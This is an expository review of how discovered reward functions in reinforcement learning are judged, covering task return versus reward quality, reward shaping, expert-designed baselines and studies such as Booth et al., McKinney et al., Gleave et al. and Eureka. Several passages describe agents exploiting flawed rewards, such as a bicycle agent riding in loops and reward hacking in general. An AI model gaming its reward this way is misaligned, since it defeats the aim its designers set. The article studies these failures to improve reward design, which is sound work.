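# Judging discovered reward functions: expert ratings, expert-designed baselines, and the gap between task return and reward quality

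## What a discovered reward function is, and two senses in which it can be good

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score. The rule that sets the score is the reward function. Traditionally, a person writes this rule by hand, which is easy enough for a game with a clear winner but much harder for a household robot or a self-driving car, where success has no obvious formula. Researchers have therefore built procedures that generate reward functions automatically. A reward function produced this way is a *discovered reward function*, and it can be good in two senses that are easy to confuse.

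### Basic terms

The usual model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process, and the definitions here follow Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ (where the robot stands, what it holds) and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The reward function $R$ gives a number for that step. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each action. Running a policy produces a *trajectory* $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

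$$G(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps from now adds 0.729 to the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A sparse reward gives a signal only on rare events such as success, while a dense one gives a signal at most steps.

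Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that most learning algorithms assume nothing about the reward except perhaps that its values stay bounded. An algorithm will therefore optimise a mistaken reward as readily as a correct one.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as an optimisation problem in its own right. It has four ingredients: a world (or a distribution of worlds), a space of candidate reward functions, a learning agent, and a score for what the agent ends up doing. They call the score a fitness function, by analogy with reproductive success. In engineering the same role falls to a *task metric*, such as the share of attempts in which a robot hand turns the object to the right position. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, restate the problem for rewards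 written as code, and in their notation the aim is

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of candidates, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm produces when it trains on $R$ in the world $M$, and $F$ is the task metric. The value of $F$ that a reward reaches in this way is its *task return*. The two versions differ in one respect. Singh and colleagues score the agent's whole lifetime, early fumbling included, so their version favours rewards that teach quickly. Ma and colleagues score the trained policy.

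The agent trains on $R$ and never on $F$, unless the designer chooses $R$ to match $F$. *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), a study of habituation that borrows this framework, calls what the designer wants the objective reward and what the agent receives the subjective reward. The formula also includes the learning algorithm, so $R^{*}$ is the best reward for a particular learner. A search can tune a reward so closely to one algorithm that the reward fails with another (*reward overfitting*).

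### Four ways to discover a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations. If a person drives the car well, the procedure looks for a reward function under which that driving would be optimal or nearly so. In the simplest versions, the designer lists features of a state, such as speed or distance to the kerb, and the output is one weight per feature, which an expert can read and question. Other versions output a neural network. Demonstrations rarely determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal, and many non-trivial rewards fit too. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

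*Learning from preferences* asks less of people. They look at two trajectories and pick the better one, and the procedure fits a reward whose returns predict the choices. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(G(\tau_2)-G(\tau_1)\big)}$$

If the first trajectory's return is higher by 2, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 88% of the time. The learned reward function is usually a neural network, sometimes several. An expert can inspect the rewards it gives to examples but can't interpret its weights individually. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that the network is trained to compare trajectories but then used to train an agent, a mismatch that may lead to poor policies.

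*Evolutionary or two-level search* addresses the reward design problem directly. An inner loop trains a policy on a candidate reward, and an outer loop scores the policy and proposes new candidates. The form of the resulting reward depends on the space the designer chose to search. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for a vector of parameters. It trains the policy on one set of environments and uses a validation score to judge how well the policy carries over to others. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which breeds new programs from existing ones, so his output was an executable formula.

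*Code from a language model* keeps the outer loop, but a language model proposes the candidates. It reads a description of the task and writes the reward as a program. One program that Ma and colleagues print adds 0.5 times a rotation term to 0.3 times a distance term and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. A roboticist can question each of those weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to a second program, which sets what the agent observes.

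Reward functions discovered from the same kind of evidence can take different forms. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) starts from demonstrations, as inverse reinforcement learning does, but has a language model write the candidates as code that people can inspect. The form matters more to an expert reviewer than how the function was found, because a reviewer can read a table of weights or a short program but has to judge a network by its behaviour on examples.

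### Why rewards that look different can be equivalent

Reading has a trap in it, though. Two reward functions can disagree at many steps and still have exactly the same optimal policies. The best-known case is *potential-based shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and add its discounted change to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from each step cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ from the next, leaving $\gamma^{H}\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term vanishes if the potential is zero where episodes end, or if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential stays bounded. Every trajectory from the same starting state then loses the same amount of return, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

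The result can look odd, as a made-up example shows. An agent walks along a corridor from A to B to C to the goal, with $\gamma=0.9$. The original reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The potential of each position is the best return available from there, which is 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B, 1 at C and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
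| B to C | 0 | 0 |
| C to goal | 1 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | −0.171 |
| C back to B | 0 | −0.19 |

The shaped reward gives no reward for reaching the goal, but walking straight to the goal is still optimal, and the agent now gets a signal as soon as it turns the wrong way. A reviewer who expected the table to include a reward for reaching the goal might well call it broken. Devidze (2024) notes in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that shaping is most informative when the potential matches the optimal values, but that the resulting dense table of numbers is harder for a person to interpret.

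*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based shaping always preserves the optimal policies, and that no other added term guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. Other bonuses can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. In a well-known case, an agent on a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly. With potential-based shaping, the agent would lose as much reward by riding away from the destination as it earned by riding towards it.

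Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. So does adding a constant, if the task never ends. If the agent can affect when an episode ends, adding a constant can change the optimal policies, because a small bonus per step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode and a small penalty can give it a reason to end early. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve optimal policies, not only shaping. Any comparison of a discovered reward with an expert's has to allow for these equivalences, or it will count differences that don't affect the optimal policies as errors.

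### A useful signal and a faithful statement

A reward function can be good in the sense that an agent trained on it performs well. Task return measures this, and it depends on both the reward function and the learner. A reward function can also be good in the sense that it correctly specifies what people want, so that more reward means an outcome they consider better. This is *reward quality*, and it does not depend on what a particular agent does with the function.

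Devidze's list of desirable properties makes a similar division. Informativeness is how quickly a reward guides an agent to good behaviour. Invariance means that whatever is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the original one. The third property, interpretability, is how easily a person can understand the function. Devidze rates a plain binary reward, given only on success, as fully invariant and interpretable but not informative. Hand-made rewards for subgoals speed up learning but may change what is optimal. Devidze's example is a robot that is rewarded for collecting rubbish and could therefore do best by making more of it. However, invariance compares the new reward with an original that the designer takes to be right, so it is only as good as that original. When people discover a reward because they could not write one down, there may be no such original.

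### The Hungry-Thirsty gridworld

A toy problem from Singh and colleagues shows most clearly that a reward function can be good in one sense but not the other. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid, where walls with gaps in them separate four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another. Their locations vary between worlds but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Besides moving, the agent can eat at the food and drink at the water. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each later step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. The task metric adds one point for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking earns no points.

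The obvious reward function copies the metric, giving a positive reward when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise. Singh and colleagues tested it among 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For each function, they trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward of each action, and took the best average score over a coarse range of learning settings.

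| State of the agent | Task metric adds | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many of the alternatives beat every reward built on the metric alone, and the best one is on the right of the table. The gap of 0.04 between the first two rows matters most. It makes thirst slightly unpleasant for a hungry agent, so the agent learns to drink long before it could have learned that drinking leads to eating. Every reward that outperformed the metric-based ones had a penalty of this kind, and performance peaked sharply at 0.04. Candidates that rewarded quenched thirst too highly produced agents that drank a lot and seldom ate.

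The winning table is peculiar as a statement of what anyone wants. Nobody in this problem cares about thirst, yet the table gives an agent that has just eaten twice as much reward if it is thirsty as if it is not. Under the rules of the world, the third row applies only when thirst returns just as the agent has eaten. This is rare, so the row's value probably made little difference to the search. Someone who read the table without knowing this would misunderstand the designer's aims.

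The same experiment also showed the opposite failure, since the plain copy of the metric states the goal faithfully but did very badly as a training signal. A variant that may also assign a negative value to hungry steps did better. Yet the two rewards can differ only by a constant and a positive scale, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged in a task without episodes. According to Singh and colleagues, the likely reason is how the learner explores. Its value estimates start near zero, so when ordinary steps give a small negative reward, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it has not tried, and it keeps trying new ones. Without negative rewards, the agent loses this push to explore.

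All of this depends on the agent's limits. Q-learning converges on an optimal policy given unlimited experience, so a hint about water would help a learner with endless time much less. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-chosen internal reward helps an agent because the agent is limited. Niekum notes that shaping speeds up learning on the same problem, while a reward of the Hungry-Thirsty sort defines a new, easier problem with a closely related solution. His evolved programs scored higher on the task than the winning table because they could use values between the steps of the original grid.

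A companion experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, shows the useful reward changing while the objective stays the same. The agent eats from two boxes that it must first open, and the metric in both conditions is the amount of food eaten. When food was there from the start, the best of about 54,000 candidates gave a hungry agent a positive reward, 0.1 or 0.2, for having a box half open. When food appeared only in the second half of a longer life, the best candidate gave −0.01 for the same state, compared with −0.05 for other hungry states. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the search covered so many candidates.

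## What task return shows about a reward, and what it hides

The winning reward in the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld won because Q-learning agents scored well after training on it. Researchers judge most discovered rewards this way. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *rollout method*, in which researchers train a policy on the reward function and then examine what the policy does. The paper traces the method to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, and *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as prevalent.

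Task return is enough for someone who needs one working policy for one environment. It is a weaker guide to reward quality, because the score depends on much besides the reward.

### The rollout method step by step

A typical evaluation runs as follows:

1. Fix the reward function.
2. Choose a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that the algorithm does not learn for itself.
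3. Choose an environment, including where the agent starts and when an episode ends.
4. Train a policy for a set number of steps, and repeat with several random seeds.
5. Run the finished policies, score them with the task metric and average the results.

Every step after the first can change the score while the reward stays the same.

| Ingredient | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | One algorithm explores enough to find a rare reward and another does not |
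| Hyperparameters | Too high a learning rate can stop training from settling |
| Training budget | A sparse reward can look useless after a short run and fine after a long one |
| Environment | Its layout decides which of the reward's values ever matter |
| Random seed | An agent may or may not stumble on the goal early |
| Task metric | A plain success rate counts a package that a robot throws to its destination as delivered |

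*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) collects cases in which hyperparameter tuning, rather than an algorithm's mathematics, explained most of its performance. In one case, a team reported that its method, SimPLe, beat an older method, Rainbow, on a benchmark of Atari games, but other researchers found that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger. Tuning could reverse a comparison between two rewards in the same way.

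The problem grows when a search uses task return to choose among candidates. *RF-Agent* (2026) gives a language model the training record of earlier rewards, including success rates and episode lengths, and prompts it to write a new reward with a higher task score. The reward selected by such a search has the highest score among many candidates tested with one learner. Some of its lead may come from a close fit to that learner, and some from luck.

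### Good scores for bad rewards, and bad scores for good ones

Gleave and colleagues divide the method's errors into false positives and false negatives. In a false positive, a bad reward scores well. Suppose an agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and people prefer A to B and B to C. A learned reward that ranks A first but C above B still sends the agent to A, so the reward gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

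Wang and colleagues also raise *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward to collect a high return without doing what people wanted. Reward hacking makes a bad reward look good only if the evaluator measures success by that reward or by a metric that shares its flaw.

In a false negative, a good reward scores badly because the agent failed to optimise it. This happened in Hungry-Thirsty with the reward that simply copied the task metric. Unstable training, unsuitable hyperparameters and bad luck can all cause false negatives.

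When a trained policy has a low task return, a partial check can separate a bad reward from a failed learner. The check compares the candidate reward's total along the trained policy's trajectories with its total along those of a policy that people already consider good. If the good policy collects more, the learner has failed to find behaviour that the reward ranks higher, so the low task return is weak evidence against the reward. If the trained policy collects more although its behaviour is worse, the reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The check needs a good policy, which isn't always available.

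Cost is a further drawback, since every candidate needs its own training runs.

### A corridor with two rewards

A made-up example shows how a false positive arises. A corridor has five cells, numbered from left to right. An agent starts in cell 3, and the goal is in cell 5. Each episode lasts two moves. One candidate reward pays 1 for reaching the goal, and the other pays 1 for every move to the right. Without discounting, the four possible episodes earn the following returns.

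| Moves | Final cell | Goal reward, goal in cell 5 | Goal reward, goal in cell 1 | Move-right reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Right, left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the goal in cell 5, moving right twice is the best behaviour under either reward, and both give 100% success. Using another algorithm or more seeds would not distinguish the two rewards, provided the learners find the optimum. If we move the goal to cell 1 and train a new policy on each reward, the goal reward still gives 100% success because it now favours moving left twice, while the move-right reward gives 0%.

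The new training is necessary because both of the old policies walk to cell 5. Running them unchanged in the new corridor would give 0% for both rewards and hide the difference between them.

Episode length also matters, because the two-move limit hid the flaw in the move-right reward. If the goal is back in cell 5, an episode continues until the agent reaches it, and $\gamma=0.9$, then walking straight to the goal earns $1+0.9=1.9$ from that reward. Stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever earns $1+0.81+0.81^2+\dots$, or about 5.3. A capable learner would therefore never reach the goal, and the rollout method would expose the bad reward at once.

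### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how much a reward's score depends on the learner. They first surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. To evaluate it, 18 had watched the agent after training, 15 had plotted a performance metric and 12 had watched the agent during training. Only two had scored example trajectories, which was the only listed method that doesn't require a trained agent.

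Thirteen of the practitioners had changed a reward because learning had stalled at an unsatisfactory level, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. So more of them had edited the reward to help the agent learn than to correct which behavior it rewarded.

Booth and colleagues borrow their definition of overfitting from ordinary machine learning, where a model can fit its training data closely and fail on new data. A *learning context* is an algorithm with its hyperparameters and an environment. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to a context $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ does worse in that context but better on average over a wider range of contexts $D$:

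$$\mathbb{E}[F\mid r_1,D_1]>\mathbb{E}[F\mid r_2,D_1]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[F\mid r_1,D]<\mathbb{E}[F\mid r_2,D]$$

Here $F$ is again the task metric. The experiments used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. For each hyperparameter setting, Booth and colleagues trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 reward tables, for 2,000 episodes per agent. They ranked the tables by the number of steps without hunger, summed over all of training.

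To compare algorithms, they added PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks. Each agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train, so repeating the full experiment with just one of these methods would have taken more than 100 days on a single machine training one agent at a time. They therefore used 107 tables that experts had written, and trained for 5,000 episodes.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and close to 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

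| Settings compared | Reward tables | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | < 0.01 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | < 0.01 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | < 0.01 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 0.62 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
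| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 0.41 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the two settings ordered about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs the same way, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

Changing the discount factor or the algorithm could greatly raise or lower an individual reward's score. Over 1,000 further runs, one table averaged about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. Another averaged about 99,000 with 0.99 and 10,000 with 0.5. One expert's table, which Booth and colleagues had picked out as an extreme case, scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs. Another 30 runs averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, which is still a large gap but smaller than the first ten runs suggested.

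These near-zero correlations are weaker evidence of overfitting than the large swings, which persisted when the experiments were repeated. The discount factor is part of the objective as well as a setting of the learner, so a reward table can encode the task at a discount of 0.99 and fail to encode it at 0.5. The score also covers all of training, so it penalises a reward that leads to slower learning even if the final policy is just as good. Random variation between runs would push any correlation towards zero, and most of the comparisons between algorithms were not statistically significant. All of these results come from a single small gridworld, a limit that Booth and colleagues acknowledge.

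The best reward differed between settings in every comparison of hyperparameters and in five of the six comparisons of algorithms. In the sixth, PPO and A2C both did best with the plain copy of the task metric, which had worked badly for Q-learning in the original experiment.

One of the winning reward tables gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every step without hunger, ignoring thirst. It came first with a discount factor of 0.99, but the rankings understated how well it worked with other discount factors. In 1,000 further runs with 0.8 and 0.5, it did at least as well as the tables that had come first there. This reward is the task metric multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged in episodes of fixed length. A reward this faithful to the task can still score badly with an unsuitable learner. Raising the learning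 rate from 0.05 to 0.25 cut its average score from about 98,000 to about 54,000.

### Thirty experts write a reward

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. The participants came from four US research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. "Expert" here means someone trained in reinforcement learning, though not necessarily with long experience. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward table, an algorithm and its hyperparameters. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

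Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric.

To test whether a submitted reward encoded the task, Booth and colleagues evaluated it without a learner. They used *value iteration*, which computes a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment, to get one policy from the submitted reward and another from the plain metric, then compared the two policies' task scores. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 (47%) did, even though the grid was just four-by-four or six-by-six.

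The distance between water and food matters because the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. On the smaller grid, the walk takes between three and nine steps, so the chance of arriving without thirst ranges from about 73% down to about 39%. One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.5 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the optimal policy still went to eat when food was near, but stayed hungry and kept collecting the 0.5 when food was far away. Anyone who had trained an agent only with food near the water would have seen it succeed.

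Participants' comments as they worked suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was by itself and gave the best state the highest reward. One reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, next best to be only hungry, worse to be only thirsty, and worst to be both, and assigned these states rewards of 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1, respectively.

An agent adds rewards up over time, so 0.3 per step for 200 steps comes to 60, while leaving the water risks a run of −1s. The optimal policy was therefore to drink indefinitely, even though the reward ranks the states plausibly. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate in this way. An expert who reviews a discovered reward one state at a time could overlook the same fault.

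Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, though this part of the study is less conclusive. They retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed hyperparameters. They counted a participant's final choice as overfit if an earlier attempt beat it by more than 20,000 points with at least one of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfit their rewards. One participant had discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

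The measure is lenient because a participant with several discarded rewards had many chances to meet it. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages over the three algorithms, the figure fell to 11 of 24 (46%). Neither version used the participant's own algorithm and settings, so neither shows that the final reward was better in the context where its designer chose it, as the formal definition requires. The figures do show that many participants had tried, but not submitted, a reward that worked better with other learners.

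Booth and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Task return is a reasonable way to choose the second reward, but the first needs some other check.

### When a fresh policy fails on a finished reward

Task return is harder to interpret when a reward is learned from preferences, because the reward and a policy usually develop together. The policy acts, a judge compares pieces of its behaviour, the reward network updates to fit the comparisons, and the policy trains further on the new reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) calls this policy the *sampler*. Most papers report how well the sampler performs. But the sampler has trained on a long series of changing rewards, so its success does not show that the final reward could train a new policy from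 scratch.

McKinney and colleagues therefore froze the finished reward and used it to train a new policy, which they call the *relearner*, from a random start. They had generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could score both policies with that reward.

One of the environments McKinney and colleagues used was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. They trained the reward network on 2,000 comparisons between 50-step segments, collected in 50 rounds. They varied only the total amount of sampler training, between 1 million and 8 million steps. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

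With more training, the samplers improved but the relearners got worse, so ranking the rewards by sampler return alone would have put them in the wrong order. McKinney and colleagues present the returns as learning curves and do not tabulate how far the relearners' returns fell.

They suggest that the problem came from the data. A sampler with a large budget soon becomes good, so nearly all the comparisons are between good runs. The network is therefore trained on few examples of the progress from bad running to good running, which a new policy has to go through. The HalfCheetah results alone don't show whether the frozen rewards scored bad behaviour wrongly or gave too weak a signal to learn from.

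A gridworld called "stay inside" shows one cause more clearly. A wall with a two-cell gap divides its 20 by 20 cells into an inner half and an outer half, and the true reward pays the agent for being inside. Samplers spent most of their time there, so the reward network got little data about the outer half and sometimes assigned spurious high rewards to cells outside. McKinney and colleagues computed the relearner's policy directly from the reward, so poor exploration cannot explain a failure. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because averaging damped the spurious peaks. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five.

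In a simpler 10-by-10 gridworld, a larger sampler budget did not harm the relearners. After 400,000 steps, however, the learned rewards began to move away from the true reward as measured by EPIC, a distance between reward functions, and task return did not reflect this change.

Gleave and colleagues had already measured a failure of this kind in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They tested rewards from four methods: one fitted the true reward values directly, one learned from preferences, and two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy and a reward against each other so that the policy resembles demonstrations. All returns below are measured with the true reward, and values closer to zero are better. Returns for fresh policies are averages over nine seeds.

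| Reward used for training | Policy trained alongside it | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward values | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but fresh policies trained on the finished AIRL rewards did five or six times worse. The preference-based reward passed the same retraining test here, so learning a reward from preferences does not always lead to the failure that McKinney and colleagues found.

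In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a human-written reward, then collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. From these preferences they learn a correction to add to the original reward, using a method that favours lowering the reward of bad steps over raising that of good ones. Because the comparisons include the trained policy's own behaviour, the data contain its mistakes, unlike the data from the high-budget samplers in HalfCheetah.

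On benchmarks that highlight reward hacking, policies trained on the repaired rewards consistently did at least as well as those trained on rewards learned from scratch or repaired by other methods. This repair method also needed substantially fewer preferences.

### Stronger tests based on return

The simplest improvement is to freeze the reward and train a new policy from a random start. This catches rewards that worked only for the policy trained alongside them. If the new policy uses the same algorithm and hyperparameters, though, the test cannot detect whether the reward is overfitted to those settings.

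Averaging over many different learners makes it unlikely that a reward scores well because of one lucky setting. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) trains agents on each reward with three related algorithms, six learning rates, three levels of random exploration and ten seeds, and averages the results of all 540 agents. This was feasible because the algorithms were simple. The same test of a reward for a robot hand would need far more computing.

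Changing the environment tests whether a reward describes the goal or only a route to it, as in the corridor. In the maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues moved the wall so that the old policies ran into it, then trained new ones. The rewards that had passed in the original maze passed again. The preference-based reward scored better than the true reward, −5.04 against −6.59. A learned reward can't be more accurate than the true one, so the difference must come from the learner or from chance.

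*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar success in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. A reward learned in still air also trained a good policy after the experimenters added wind.

What such a test can find depends on what it changes. The move-right reward would pass in a corridor of any length, as long as the goal was on the right. Wind makes landing harder but doesn't change what counts as a good landing, so the LunarLander result shows that the reward is robust to new physics, but not whether it would work with a different landing site.

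A task metric that separates kinds of failure can also help. *CriticHack* (2026) trains robot policies on frozen rewards computed from images, and counts attempts on the wrong object as well as successes. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish those attempts from ones in which the robot achieves nothing. In a task with drawers, training on the product of a visual reward called Robometer and a separate success verifier raised success by 15.5 ± 3.6 percentage points, but wrong-object failures showed no clear change (−0.6 ± 2.8 points).

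All of these tests share a limit that Gleave and colleagues demonstrated with a reward they designed to be deceptive. "Mirage" equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot in the maze, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to pass it. The fresh policies found it and scored about −30, but they might have missed it with a shorter training run or a less thorough learner. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box has predictive power only for the transitions that occur during testing.

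Even with a perfect learner, task return tests only part of a reward, because the learner pursues whatever the reward ranks highest in the given environment. In the example with states A, B and C, the mistake about B and C goes undetected unless a tester makes A unreachable. Every such test also needs a task metric that people trust, and many researchers turn to reward discovery because they cannot write one down.

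## Expert-designed rewards as a baseline

A task return is hard to interpret by itself. If a robot hand succeeds in 60% of its attempts after training on a discovered reward, that reward may be poor if the task is easy, or excellent if the task is hard. Many papers on reward discovery therefore compare this return with the return of the same learner trained on a reward that an expert wrote for the task. The comparison holds the learner and the environment fixed, but its result also depends on how good the expert's reward was.

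### The human-normalised score

Researchers usually train separate policies on the discovered reward, the expert-designed reward and the sparse task metric itself, with the same algorithm, hyperparameters and number of training steps. They then score all the policies with the task metric. The policies trained on the metric show how much the task needed a designed reward. If agents learn the task well from the metric alone, the other two rewards can improve only slightly on that result.

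Task metrics come in different units, such as metres from a target or seconds before a pole falls, so averaging over tasks requires a common scale. Ma and colleagues use the *human-normalised score*:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{Method}-\text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human}-\text{Sparse}|}$$

The three terms are the task returns from the discovered reward, the sparse metric and the expert's reward. A score of 0 means the discovered reward did no better than the metric alone. A score of 1 means it matched the expert's reward, provided the expert's reward beat the metric. Three made-up cases show how the formula behaves.

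| Sparse | Human | Discovered | Gain over human | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3 | 1.1 | 10 |

In the second case the discovered reward beats the expert's by less than in the first, but its score is almost seven times as high because the formula divides by the expert's improvement over the metric, which was tiny. Such scores are also unstable, since this one would halve to 5 if new training runs put the expert's return at 2.2 instead of 2.1. In the third case the expert's reward did worse than the metric. The absolute value keeps the discovered reward's score positive, but the expert's score is −1, so a score of 1 no longer means matching the expert.

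### Eureka's search and its main result

The study that set the pattern for these comparisons is Eureka, in which a language model, GPT-4, writes rewards as code. The search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the environment's source code that defines what the agent observes. It does not see the existing reward.
2. It writes 16 candidate programs. Each returns the total reward and the value of every term in it.
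3. The learner trains one policy on each candidate, and the task metric scores the policies.
4. A script writes up the best candidate's training record as text, listing the metric and the value of each term at intervals. Ma and colleagues call this *reward reflection*.
5. GPT-4 reads the best program and its record and writes 16 new candidates. If a term hardly changed during training, for example, the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping it.
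6. After five rounds, the search returns the best program from any round. The whole procedure then restarts from scratch, for five searches per task.

Both the repeated rounds and the written record improved the results. Making 32 attempts in a single round did worse than making 16 in each of two rounds. Giving GPT-4 only the metric, without the values of the reward terms, lowered the average normalised score on nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

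Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks. Nine came from Isaac Gym, a robotics simulator, and ranged from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robot hand. The other 20 came from a benchmark of two-handed tasks, such as opening a bottle or stacking blocks. Both sets of tasks come with expert-designed rewards. For each final reward, the team trained five new policies, took the best of ten checkpoints from each run, and averaged the results.

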